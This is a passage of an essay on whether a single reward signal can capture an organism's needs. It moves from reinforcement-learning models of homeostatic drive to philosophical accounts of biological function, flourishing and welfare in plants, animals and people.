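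The evolutionary reply has an exception, because expected offspring is the right measure only when dangers strike animals independently. Suppose animals live for a year, and bold ones leave 4 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, while cautious ones leave 1 in either. Over one wet and one dry year, a bold lineage dies out and a cautious one stays the same size. If half of a lineage is bold each year, it grows by a factor of 2.5 in the wet year and shrinks by half in the dry one, ending up 25 per cent larger. The mixture does better than either pure strategy, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A biologist can still rank the strategies with one number, the lineage's long-run growth rate, but cannot calculate it from a single animal's expected number of offspring.

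### Equal drives and different needs

Even a number that ranks every state of the body correctly may not be enough for an animal to decide what to do. With the exponents 4 and 2, a water deficit of 5 alone gives a drive of 25, and so does a food deficit of 5 alone. In the first case, two units of water would reduce the drive to 9, while two units of food would raise it slightly. In the second case, the effects are reversed. An animal that sensed only a drive of 25 would not know whether to look for water or food.

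An agent therefore has to track the variables separately. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes agents that keep a running record, called a stock, of how far each variable is from its target. A function then turns this record into one number for ranking outcomes. This lets the same agent pursue different amounts without new training. For example, it collects three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

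The paper also describes a version that counts only deficits, so that a sated agent has no reason to make itself hungry again. In that version, the designer has to choose a fixed weight for each deficit.

### How drive reduction values death

Suppose an animal gets reward for reducing its drive until it dies, and nothing afterwards. An animal that stayed alive with its drive stuck at the same level would also get nothing more, because its drive would never change. The two animals' totals are therefore equal. If $D_T$ is the drive at death and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the penalty for dying at step $T$ is the same as the penalty for keeping that drive for ever:

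$$\gamma^T D_T = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_T.$$

On this measure, dying of thirst is no worse than staying equally thirsty forever, and dying with no unmet needs carries no penalty. Suppose a hawk kills a vole that has just eaten and drunk its fill. The vole's drive is 0, and its future reward is also 0. If it had escaped, and its drive had then risen to 1 and stayed there, its future reward would have been −1, so the measure rates being killed as better for the vole than escaping.

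Reproductive value avoids this problem because it is zero for a dead animal and positive for one that may still breed. We could repair the drive measure by adding a large enough bonus for every step the animal stays alive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 per step is worth 2 to a vole that lives forever, which makes escaping better than dying, but a bonus of 0.05 is worth only 0.5, so dying is still better.

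The size of the bonus matters because an animal's choices affect how long it lives. An economist can move the zero point of utility without changing any predictions, but under Bowling and colleagues' theorem we can change only the unit of reward. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step would favour longer histories over shorter ones. The designer therefore has to decide how much need is worth enduring to stay alive, which the formula for drive does not specify. A finite penalty for crossing a lethal limit requires the same decision. An infinite penalty avoids it, but then we need two numbers again, with survival always ranked ahead of need.

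### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that pursuing a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. To minimize its hunger, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Silver and colleagues think that many other rewards, such as surviving longer or feeling less pain, would produce similar abilities.

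They may be right, but hunger would still not be a good measure of everything a squirrel needs. A squirrel that cared only about hunger would drink only so that it could keep eating.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward cannot account for some aspects of animal and artificial intelligence. They grant that evolution has one objective, reproductive fitness, but argue that the animals it produces have several objectives, which no single reward can combine.

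One of their arguments concerns weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues mention as a way to combine objectives. Suppose an animal lacks 10 units of food and 10 of water, and can have 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or a mix of 4 units of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, the mix is always worth 4, while the better of the other two options is worth at least 5. So no choice of weights makes the mix the best option. The formula for drive ranks it first, because drive would be about 51 after the mix and 100 after either of the others. The argument is a good one against weighted sums, but it does not rule out all single-number measures.

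Their main biological argument is that one reward signal could not combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or even days. But one reward can combine consequences that arrive at different times. If a burn does damage every second and hunger becomes dangerous only after days, an animal that maximizes its total reward will deal with the burn first.

The argument is stronger if an animal discounts pain and hunger at different rates. Suppose avoiding pain now is worth 10, avoiding hunger now is worth 6, and each step of delay multiplies the first value by 0.5 and the second by 0.99. Avoiding the pain is worth more if both are about to happen, but if both are one step away, the values are 5 and 5.94, so avoiding the hunger is worth more. This violates the fifth axiom because the same delay multiplies the two values by different factors. The first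 four axioms can still hold, so each whole history can still have a single utility, but the rewards that make it up would have to depend on the time as well as on the latest event.

Vamplew and colleagues also base an argument on the number of signals involved in a single need. Taste receptors, signals from ingestion and detectors of the blood's concentration all influence how much an animal values salt. The body therefore measures one nutrient in several ways, but this does not show that the measurements serve goals that cannot be combined. Several measurements can contribute to one estimate, as when three thermometers are used to estimate a room's temperature.

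How much water is worth a given amount of food depends on the state of the body. This is not a decisive objection to using a single reward, because the reward can change with that state as long as the agent keeps track of it.

### When one number is useful

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish what a way of representing a goal can express from what it makes easy to compute or learn. For example, eating out less and cooking at home more are similar goals, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start by thinking of a dish to cook.

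A single reward that depends only on the latest event makes planning easier, because an agent can work backwards from later states, as in the example of the bird at dusk. Other ways of representing goals can express more, but some make this calculation harder.

Extra reward meant to speed up learning can also change which behaviour is best. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to improve on the previous day's time but does not mind getting slower. The runner's best strategy is to repeatedly get slower and improve again. An animal rewarded for reducing its thirst but not punished for becoming thirsty would likewise have a reason to keep making itself thirsty. The formula for drive prevents this by subtracting as much reward when drive rises as it adds when drive falls.

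An agent that keeps separate values for separate needs can adapt at once when its needs change, as in the reward bases model. Vamplew and colleagues point out that it can also keep learning about goals that do not matter to it now. Hamidi and Deacon cite simulations in which agents made up of several competing learners did better in changing environments than agents with one reward. An agent can have these advantages even if a single number ranks all its outcomes.

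Finding the right number may be difficult even when one exists. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* cites a 2023 study in which Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most cautious of these functions would have given an acceptable score to a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The designers had put safety on the same scale as their other aims but had set the penalty for crashes far too low.

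## Where the body's standards of good and bad come from

When engineers set a self-driving car's penalty for crashing too low, we can call it a mistake because we know what they wanted the car to do. Nobody designed the human body, so if 37 °C is the right temperature for it and 32 °C is wrong, something other than a designer's purpose must make that true. The formula for drive takes the setpoint as given, so it can't explain why the setpoint is right.

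A common state can still be bad, as hunger is during a famine, so a body temperature of 37 °C is not right just because it is usual. Philosophers of biology have looked for a better standard in the body's evolutionary history and in what a body must do to stay alive.

### Standards from natural selection

If the ancestors whose bodies stayed near 37 °C left the most offspring, natural selection explains why our bodies stay there too. On the etiological account of function, this history also sets a standard, because a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is their function, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping having kept our ancestors alive.

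In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) trace this approach to the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if both X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X being there. This definition is too broad. Someone who is too heavy to exercise may stay heavy for lack of exercise, but preventing exercise is not the function of their weight. Later versions therefore require that X was selected for doing Z. They can also explain malfunction. A diseased heart that has never pumped properly is still supposed to pump, because pumping is why hearts exist.

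The etiological account distinguishes fever from cocaine use, although both raise a setpoint in the formula for drive. If a higher temperature helped our ancestors to survive infections, a feverish body is working as it should. Rats' brains did not evolve to maintain a supply of cocaine, so when the drug raises a rat's setpoint, its regulatory system is malfunctioning, even though each infusion reduces its drive.

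Selection did not necessarily make 37 °C the best possible temperature, though. Hamidi and Deacon stress that organisms tend to evolve to do well enough, and that chance also affects what they inherit. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherited their rewards through a cycle of births and deaths. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Selection may leave a standard imprecise when it makes little difference to survival.

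### Rewards that serve fitness without measuring it

An animal cannot sense how many descendants it will have, so selection has to work through things the animal can sense. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated what kind of reward selection might produce. Their agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one each time it ate. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and at each step after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again.

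The agents learned from a reward that depended only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of this reward and measured how much fitness agents gained over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many versions did better than one that copied fitness, with one value for having just eaten and another for being hungry. All of these better versions punished thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to an agent that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some rewards kept the agents better supplied with water, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

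In another simulation, agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of each agent's life, which was 10,000 steps. The best reward made opening a box slightly better than doing nothing, even for a hungry agent that found no food inside. Agents with this reward spent that time opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because they expected worms wherever they had found them before. They caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random caught 60.5.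 Birds given the best reward caught 408.7. That reward gave a little weight to eating and much more to doing things the bird had not done recently, which kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

The best reward differs from fitness because the agents are limited. If an agent could learn for long enough in a stable world, and could sense everything relevant, a reward that copied fitness would eventually lead it to the fittest behaviour. Real animals have short lives and sense only part of their surroundings, so we should expect them to find some things rewarding that neither add offspring directly nor correct a deficit. Curiosity may be one example.

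These simulations show how a standard of fitness can give rise to other standards, but not where the standard of fitness comes from. Singh and colleagues could call one reward better than another because they had decided in advance to measure fitness by counting meals, and a different reward would have scored highest if they had counted drinks.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls evolved rewards "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it, and so stands in for the slower process of natural selection eliminating animals that eat such berries. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can foresee the pain avoids the bush. Even a cell's membrane is a selector, since it lets nutrients in and keeps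 toxins out. All selectors can be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but natural selection tends to remove animals that make the same mistake systematically.

Heylighen argues that organisms never combine these selectors into one utility, because each covers a different part of the problem and a different span of time. That does not follow, because separate values can still be added up, as in the reward bases model. The simulations with food and water can't settle the question either, because Singh and colleagues tested only single-number rewards.

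### A body without ancestors

Suppose that a chance collision of particles this morning produced an exact duplicate of a living person. Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, thinks an organism could conceivably arise this way, and that a theory of what organisms are should not rule it out. The duplicate's heart pumps, and its body shivers when cold. But the duplicate has no ancestors, so on the etiological account its heart has no function and 37 °C is not the right temperature for its body.

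A defender of the etiological account can accept this. A perfect copy of a banknote is not money unless it has the right origin, and perhaps functions also depend on origin. And biologists study real organisms, all of which have ancestors. This is a reasonable defence of how biologists use the word "function". It is less convincing as an account of what is good or bad for a body, because a doctor who found the duplicate freezing would have the same reason to warm it as to warm anyone else.

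Hamidi and Deacon raise a more realistic version of the problem. Homeostatic theories derive reward from setpoints and attribute the setpoints to evolution. But natural selection can't start until there are things that survive and copy themselves. If those first things could succeed or fail at surviving, they already had a standard of good and bad that did not come from selection.

### Standards from self-maintenance

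A living cell continually makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that holds them together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". The process is precarious, meaning that damage or a lack of supplies can easily stop it, and then the organism dies. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses "vulnerability" to mean that a body in a bad state is less able to correct that state. For instance, someone who gets cold enough loses the use of their fingers and can't light a fire.

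The organisational account of function starts from this dependence. A trait's function is its contribution to maintaining the system it belongs to, and so to maintaining itself. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart muscle, so the heart is still there partly because it pumps. This is the loop Wright described, but within a single life. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, derive norms from it. On their account, to say that a body is supposed to stay within a certain range of temperatures means that it will cease to exist if it leaves that range. The duplicate will die at the same temperatures as anyone else, so the same norms apply to it.

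This account explains lethal limits better than it explains setpoints. A human body can exist at 36 °C or 38 °C, so the need to exist does not single out 37 °C. One could rank temperatures by the chance of survival they give, as biologists did for small birds in winter. But the ranking may depend on how long the body has to last, which the account does not specify. For example, letting its temperature fall may be a starving bird's best chance of surviving the night but a poor way to live through the summer.

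### Flames, storms and offspring

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, which burns and produces more heat. A hurricane draws in moist air, and the heat released as the moisture condenses keeps the winds going. If a norm is a condition that a system must meet to keep existing, then the flame is supposed to stay hot and the hurricane is supposed to stay over warm water. *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) objects that the organisational account admits too many systems, and argues that three ways of avoiding this result fail.

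Mossio and colleagues limit functions to systems that are "closed" and "differentiated", meaning roughly that their distinct parts maintain one another, as the heart and lungs do. Critics answer that the number of parts depends on who is describing the system. For example, one can divide a burning candle into a wick, a pool of melted wax and a current of rising air, each of which affects the others.

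Heylighen contrasts a thirsty animal, which goes looking for water, with a river, which simply stops in a drought. This comparison is more helpful than his claim that an organism has a drive of its own, while an outside force drives a flame or a hurricane. That can't be the whole difference, because animals depend on outside energy too.

Hamidi and Deacon look to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and disorder, for the difference. A candle flame burns its wax as fast as it can and so puts itself out. They describe a hypothetical virus-like particle that would instead preserve itself by combining two chemical processes. In one, catalysts help to produce each other, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would soon exhaust itself, but the catalysts also produce the material for the container, so it tends to form around them and keeps them from reacting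 unchecked. When the container is damaged, the catalysts rebuild it.

Such a particle would differ from a flame in the right way, and selection could start from it. But the contrast with living things is less sharp than it sounds, because bacteria in a sealed flask also eat their sugar until it is gone. Hamidi and Deacon say that the particle can succeed or fail at persisting, by a standard nobody has to impose on it. But the physics describes only what holds the particle together and what breaks it up. Calling its breakup a failure already assumes that persistence is the particle's goal.

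Reproduction raises a different problem, because semen does nothing to keep a male alive. In 2006 the philosopher Craig Delancey proposed one definition for functions that sustain an organism and another for those that produce a new one. Others had stretched the original definition, so that a trait maintains itself if it leads to a trait of the same type in the offspring. But if the focus is on the trait, a tumour might also count as having a function, because it promotes its own growth. Saborido and colleagues ask instead what maintains the whole organisation. They argue that parent and offspring together form a system that maintains itself in the same sense as a single organism does, and that semen has a function in this larger system.

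Some philosophers think this turns the organisational account back into the etiological one, because a male's semen would get its function from what happened in earlier generations. Defenders of the organisational account reply that they are describing how the parts depend on one another, not which came first. Even if they are right, the standard now belongs to something larger than the individual. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns, for example, so spawning doesn't help the parent, though it maintains the system of parent and offspring.

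### Feelings as reports on the state of life

Damasio and Damasio also begin with the regulation of life, but add that some animals can feel how well it is going. Hunger, thirst, malaise and well-being each have a content, an intensity and a valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Together these give a quick impression of whether the body's state is good for continued health or needs correcting. A person trapped under water would automatically struggle for air even without feeling anything. Feelings are more useful when no automatic response is enough, and Damasio and Damasio think feelings prompted people to invent things like tools and farming. But people acting on their feelings can also choose badly, for example by eating whatever is most comforting.

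A feeling can misrepresent the state of the body only if something else determines what that state is and whether it is good. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so a person poisoned by carbon monoxide may die without feeling short of air. Damasio and Damasio can accept such errors, because in their account the regulation of life comes first and feelings convey how it is going. Feelings are then evidence of whether the body is meeting its standards, but they do not create those standards. They do add something that flames and storms lack, since an animal that feels cold is not indifferent to being cold.

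### From a standard to a reason

Showing that organisms are governed by standards does not show that anyone has reason to care whether they meet them. The malaria parasite must meet certain conditions to go on existing, and it has traits that natural selection favoured for meeting them, so both accounts of function give it standards. A doctor has excellent reasons to make it fail by those standards, and it would be odd to think that the doctor must weigh those reasons against some reason to help the parasite.

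One could reply that a standard gives a reason only to the organism it belongs to. Saborido and colleagues say something close to this when they write that a self-maintaining system's activity has "an intrinsic relevance for itself", because its existence depends on that activity. That is true if "relevance" means that the activity affects whether the system survives. But heat also affects whether a flame keeps burning, and hardly anyone thinks a flame has a reason to stay lit.

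Biology can establish that a person must eat to stay alive. To conclude that the person ought to eat, we also need the premise that there is reason to stay alive. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. People usually leave the premise unstated because it is so obvious. A hunger striker shows that the argument depends on it, because she knows what her body needs but thinks something else matters more.

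Appealing to natural selection leaves the same gap. Heylighen holds that selection promotes selfishness and explains people's desire to dominate others. If a history of selection were enough to give us reasons, we would have a reason to dominate our neighbours whenever our ancestors had gained by doing so.

Naturalists try to explain value using only what science describes. One way is to say that being good for an organism is the same thing as keeping it going, just as water is the same thing as H₂O. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore objected to such definitions because we can know that something has the natural property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The naturalist can answer that people who knew no chemistry could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. This is a good answer to Moore, but it shows only that such an identity is possible. Chemists accept that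 water is H₂O because this explains how water behaves. The claim that goodness is self-maintenance would need similar support from what we have reason to do, and parents who risk their lives for their children count against it.

Another approach starts from the kind of life a species leads. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge people much as we judge an oak by its roots, and that acting on good reasons is part of how human beings live well. This makes reasons part of the standard from the beginning, but it needs an idea of living well that does not already depend on what we ought to value. Tugby tentatively suggests that a sharp line between organisms and everything else may require a notion of flourishing that has moral import. If so, a naturalist cannot first identify organisms' standards in purely biological terms and then derive value from them, because those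 standards already presuppose value.

A more promising approach appeals to feelings and desires. People who are freezing want to be warm, and many philosophers think that this desire, or the unpleasantness of the cold, is enough to give them a reason to find shelter. This explains why a person has a reason and a flame does not. But on this view the reason comes from what the person feels or wants, which need not match what the body requires. Someone dying painlessly of carbon monoxide poisoning has no unpleasant feeling to escape, though most people in that position would want to live if they knew they were dying. And a shivering person would have a reason to get warm even if the body's 37 °C set point were an accident of history.

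## Whether meeting the body's standards is what is good for an organism

A freezing person who finds shelter feels better, gets what they want and has a body that works as it should. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes the shelter good for the person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Their views all imply that the shelter is good for the person, so telling the views apart requires cases where some of these benefits occur without the others, such as a plant that someone waters, a well-fed animal in a bare cage, and a person in perfect health who is miserable.

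### Four theories of welfare

According to the pleasure theory, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. So water does nothing for a plant's welfare, because plants presumably feel nothing. A caged animal is badly off if it is bored or frightened, and a miserable person is badly off no matter how good their blood tests are.

On the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. The plant has no desires, so water does not benefit it on this theory either. The animal may have few unmet desires if it has never lived outside the cage. The miserable person might even be doing quite well if, for example, she is a novelist writing the book she most wants to write.

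According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a 2019 book by the philosopher John Basl, Basl calls these theories "mind-only" and "mind-world". He contrasts them with "world-only" theories, on which welfare can depend on facts that have nothing to do with consciousness. Aristotle, for example, thought that a woman without true friends lacks something even if she believes she has them. (A desire theorist could agree, as long as she wants real friends.)

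Philippa Foot's theory of flourishing is also world-only. She started from Michael Thompson's observation about sentences such as "the Asian elephant has four legs". Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, explains that such a sentence is part of a description of how elephants live, not a statistic or a claim about every elephant, so it would stay true even if every living elephant had lost a leg to disease. An elephant with three legs falls short of that description, so it is defective in that respect.

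An organism can depart from the description of its kind without being defective. *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot* (Land, 2019) includes Foot's example of two birds. A peacock without a bright tail is defective because the tail has a function, whereas a blue tit without the blue spot on its head is merely unusual. On Lott's reading, something is good for an individual if it helps it live the life of its kind.

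Kallhoff (2022), in *Plants in Ethics*, says that a flourishing plant can perform its vital functions, complete its life cycle and show the characteristics typical of its species. On this account, water is good for a plant because the plant needs it to do these things. Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted in CEFAW's *Animal Flourishing Annotated Bibliography*, holds that "flourishing" means the same thing for plants, animals and people, since each needs to develop the powers distinctive of its species. Philippa Foot agreed that one pattern of judgement covers them all, but she thought that a good human life involves much more than staying alive and reproducing. It also includes such things as friendship and the enjoyment of pursuing the right ends, so a healthy but miserable person lacks part of it.

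Gary Varner bases welfare on biological function instead. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, gives Varner's definition, on which an organism has a biological interest in something if that thing would fulfil a function, in the etiological sense, of one of its parts. Varner thinks that animals with feelings also have interests based on their desires. His example is a cat called Nanci, who badly wants to go outside but has a biological interest in staying indoors, away from fleas and accidents.

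| Theory | Watered plant | Well-fed animal in a bare cage | Healthy but miserable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | No benefit | Badly off if it feels bad | Badly off |
| Satisfied desire | No benefit | Badly off if it wants what it can't have | Depends on what they want |
| Flourishing | Benefits | Nourished, but unable to live the life of its kind | Healthy, but missing part of a good human life |
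| Fulfilled function | Benefits | Digestion works, but other functions lie idle | Biologically well off, though Varner would also count frustrated desires |

### From functions to welfare

Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, examines the usual case for thinking that an organism without feelings can be well or badly off. In the version that Basl developed, partly with Ronald Sandler, it goes roughly like this:

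1. The parts of a plant have functions. Roots, for example, take up water.
2. A function is something that a part is supposed to do, so the plant has ends, such as surviving and reproducing.
3. Reaching an end is good for whatever has that end.
4. Therefore water is good for the plant, even if the plant feels nothing.

Basl gets the plant's ends from natural selection. Moosavi doubts that selection can supply them, because it explains only why roots exist and take up water. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays because of an effect it has, but nobody thinks it is there in order to create a backwash, or that it gains anything by staying.

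She also thinks step 3 confuses having a purpose with benefiting when it is fulfilled. The purpose of an exercise routine is to make someone fitter, but the routine itself doesn't benefit when that happens.

Moosavi's own version starts from the value instead of trying to derive it. In her view, we call an effect a function only if we already take it to be good for someone or something. If the roots of a wild tree have a function, something benefits from what they do. We would say the roots had this function even if no person or animal had any use for the tree, so she concludes that the tree itself benefits.

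One could object that Moosavi has assumed what she set out to prove. She replies that philosophers of biology defend this view of functions for reasons unrelated to plant welfare, so an opponent can't simply dismiss it. That seems right, but someone who doubts that plants have a welfare can say that roots have functions only in the sense that selection favoured what they do. This wouldn't change how they do botany. Moosavi accepts that her argument depends on a disputed view of functions and can't establish independently which things have interests or what those interests are.

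### Knives, tractors and artificial organisms

The best-known objection to the function argument is that tools have functions too. A chef's knife has a curved blade so that the cook can rock it. If having parts with functions is enough for welfare, then the knife has welfare too. Dussault cites Steve Sapontzis, who observes that a tractor "needs" oil but oiling it is in the farmer's interest, not the tractor's. Sapontzis thinks watering wheat is likewise in the farmer's interest, not the wheat's.

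According to Dunnington, Basl accepts that tools such as corkscrews and computers have a welfare but thinks it has no moral importance. Moosavi asks why it never matters. We owe nothing to a corkscrew, but this may be because nothing is good or bad for it.

A car with a self-destruct button is a harder case for Basl's position. The designer selected the button to blow up the car, so pressing it fulfils one of the car's ends, but it is hard to believe that this is good for the car.

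Varner excludes tools by counting only functions that come from natural selection, but this also excludes some organisms. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, discusses Sune Holm's thought experiment about Arto, an artificial organism that can only sustain itself and reproduce. Arto's membrane works as a filter, and a tear in it seems as bad for Arto as it would be for a bacterium. But Arto has no ancestors, so by Varner's definition it has no biological interests.

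Holm concluded that interests depend on self-maintenance instead, and he returned to the problem in *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017). Basl objects that this view may imply that candle flames and hurricanes have interests. It is also unclear why self-maintenance should matter so much, since a patient on life support does less to maintain their own body than a healthy person does but can be harmed at least as easily.

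Basl would rather keep the appeal to selection and count selection by designers too. Arto then has interests because someone chose its membrane for its filtering. This still leaves out chance duplicates. Basl says torture would be bad for a duplicate dog because it would have feelings, but a duplicate oak would gain nothing from the rain that benefits an ordinary oak. He compares the duplicate oak to gears that happen to fall into the arrangement of a clock. In his view, the gears are not a clock and have no purpose that could be frustrated by a failure to wind them.

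The comparison is less convincing if a clock's purpose comes from the people who use it, as Paul Taylor thought. He called the goals of machines derivative and those of living things original. Basl and Sandler replied that goals that come from outside can still be one's own, since people get many of their goals from their parents. Moosavi answered that where a goal came from does not matter. A car carries people, but it also makes noise and pollutes the air, and only our interests make carrying people its function. Farmers bred Merino sheep for their wool, but a sheep's heart and legs would serve the sheep even if nobody wanted wool.

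Her account has the most believable results, since it includes the sheep and probably Arto but excludes the knife. But she reaches these results by assuming that a sheep can benefit from its parts and a knife cannot, and a sceptic would want that explained in Arto's case.

### When a working part does its owner no good

Even in ordinary organisms, a part can do what selection favoured and still harm the organism. For example, a plant from a warm, wet climate might have leaf pores that release a lot of water vapour, which keeps it cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores will go on releasing vapour as they did in the plant's ancestors, and the plant may dry out.

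Defenders of the selection view can describe the function more generally. Perhaps the pores are supposed to release water at a rate that suits the surroundings, or simply to help the plant survive and reproduce. On either description, the pores are failing. Describing functions more generally also lets Basl explain why a new mutation can be good for a plant, since it can help the plant reach an end its ancestors also had. The drawback is that the detailed functions then matter to the plant's welfare only as means to survival and reproduction.

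Survival and reproduction can conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, William FitzPatrick argues that selection favours traits that spread copies of an organism's genes. Such traits often help the organism too, but its welfare affects selection only when it affects how the genes spread. Dussault gives the example of a honeybee, which typically dies from stinging to protect the hive. A bee with a defective sting could live longer and suffer less.

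In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi uses the organisational account of function to defend Foot against this kind of objection. Her defence may help show that biology has room for functions that serve the organism. But in her paper on the function argument, she also argues that a loop of causes is not enough to make the organism's survival good.

Foot's standard also has a problem with individuals that do well in an unusual way. Deer typically escape predators by running. Land concludes that if a deer escaped by camouflage instead, Foot would have to deny that it is good at escaping predators, however long it lives. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, thinks that judging individuals by the typical life of their species gives the wrong result when they have adapted in their own way. Foot could reply that the deer is a poor specimen but still benefits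 from its camouflage, which lets it go on grazing and breeding. This is a sensible answer, but it requires her to separate being a good deer from doing well more sharply than Lott's reading allows.

### Health, excellence and welfare

As Dussault explains, L. Wayne Sumner thinks biological theories of welfare consistently confuse being a good example of one's kind with having a life that goes well for oneself. A person can be an excellent human being even though their life could have gone better for them. For example, someone who has developed their talents to a high level might look back with pride and still wish they had spent more time just hanging out.

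Sumner thinks people's attitudes explain the "for them" in "good for them". On his view, a person's life goes well for them because it goes well by their own concerns. He allows that someone might find another explanation that also works for plants, but he doesn't think anyone has. Basl says reaching its ends is good for a plant because the ends belong to the plant. Dussault doubts that belonging to the organism is enough. A rock's ability to fall belongs to the rock, but it has nothing to do with how well things go for the rock.

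Dussault therefore gives up the claim that plants have welfare and says instead that they have health. When we say nutrients are good for a plant, we mean they help its parts work normally, but when we say something is good for a person, we usually mean it improves their welfare. Health and welfare often rise and fall together, but not always. Suppose someone who will never want children catches a disease whose only effect is to make them sterile. They are less healthy, but they may be better off because they no longer need contraception.

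Dussault thinks health does not depend on welfare, though some philosophers of medicine would object that health has to be defined by its effect on welfare. Biologists routinely describe plants as diseased. If plants have no welfare, that definition implies that these biologists are confused. Dussault thinks it is simpler to reject the definition.

Dussault objects to the view that a plant's welfare is just its health by pointing out that animals have parts with functions too. If normal function measures only health in a bee, we need a reason to think it measures welfare in a tree. This argument isn't conclusive, because an organism without feelings might have a simpler kind of welfare. But nobody has explained what we would learn about the tree by calling its health welfare, and Dussault's distinction between health and welfare fits the case of a healthy but miserable person better than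 a purely biological theory does.

### Is it good to be stable?

A stable body might be what is good for an animal, whatever we say about plants. In the simplest version of this idea, an animal is better off the closer its internal variables stay to their setpoints. Salmon, fevers, exercise and cages each pose a different problem for this version.

Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to spawn, waste away as they swim upstream, and die soon after spawning. A salmon with a defect that kept it in the sea would stay in better condition and probably live longer. If spawning is good for the salmon, stability can't be all that matters. But Dussault uses the same case to argue that the salmon would be better off with the defect, and that normal function is therefore not what is good for it. The case shows that a salmon's good can't consist in both stability and normal function, but it doesn't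 by itself refute the stability theory.

Allostasis doesn't show that spawning is good for the parent. A mouse that drinks before sleep is less dehydrated when it wakes, but a salmon that uses up its body to spawn doesn't survive to benefit. A theory based on fitness does favour spawning, because a salmon that stays at sea leaves no offspring. So does Foot's theory, because swimming upstream to spawn is part of how salmon live.

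Lott defends a similar view about bull elk, which fight over females and sometimes die of their injuries. He argues that the injuries are bad for an elk, but using its ability to fight is good for it. The argument works for elk because they can fight without getting hurt. It is harder to believe about Pacific salmon, because they can't survive spawning.

Fever is a problem for anyone who thinks the body should stay at its usual temperature. If two degrees of fever help clear an infection, a body that stayed at 37 °C would be worse off. If the stability theorist replies that the setpoint has moved, then every fever counts as good, including one that outlasts the infection or rises high enough to damage the brain. An allostatic theory does better, because it makes the fever's value depend on how the fever affects the body's later state. On a fitness theory, the value likewise depends on whether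 the fever raises the patient's chance of surviving and having children.

By contrast, a theory based on past selection has the same problem here as it had with the leaf pores. If an antibiotic is already clearing the infection and the fever adds only discomfort, the fever no longer helps the patient, even though it is still doing what selection favoured.

Exercise disturbs the body in order to strengthen it. A hard run raises the heart rate and body temperature, uses up fuel and can damage muscle fibres. An allostatic theorist can weigh this against the later benefit. Suppose an unfit person's drive is 1 at every step. Training raises it to 4 for one step and then lowers it to 0.5 for good. (Real fitness doesn't last like that.) With a discount factor of 0.9, the weighted average of the drive is

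$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.85,$$

so training is better than staying unfit, which gives an average of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the average after training is 1.2, so staying unfit is better. The discount factor may explain why some people don't exercise. But it would be odd to say that training is bad for someone merely because they are impatient.

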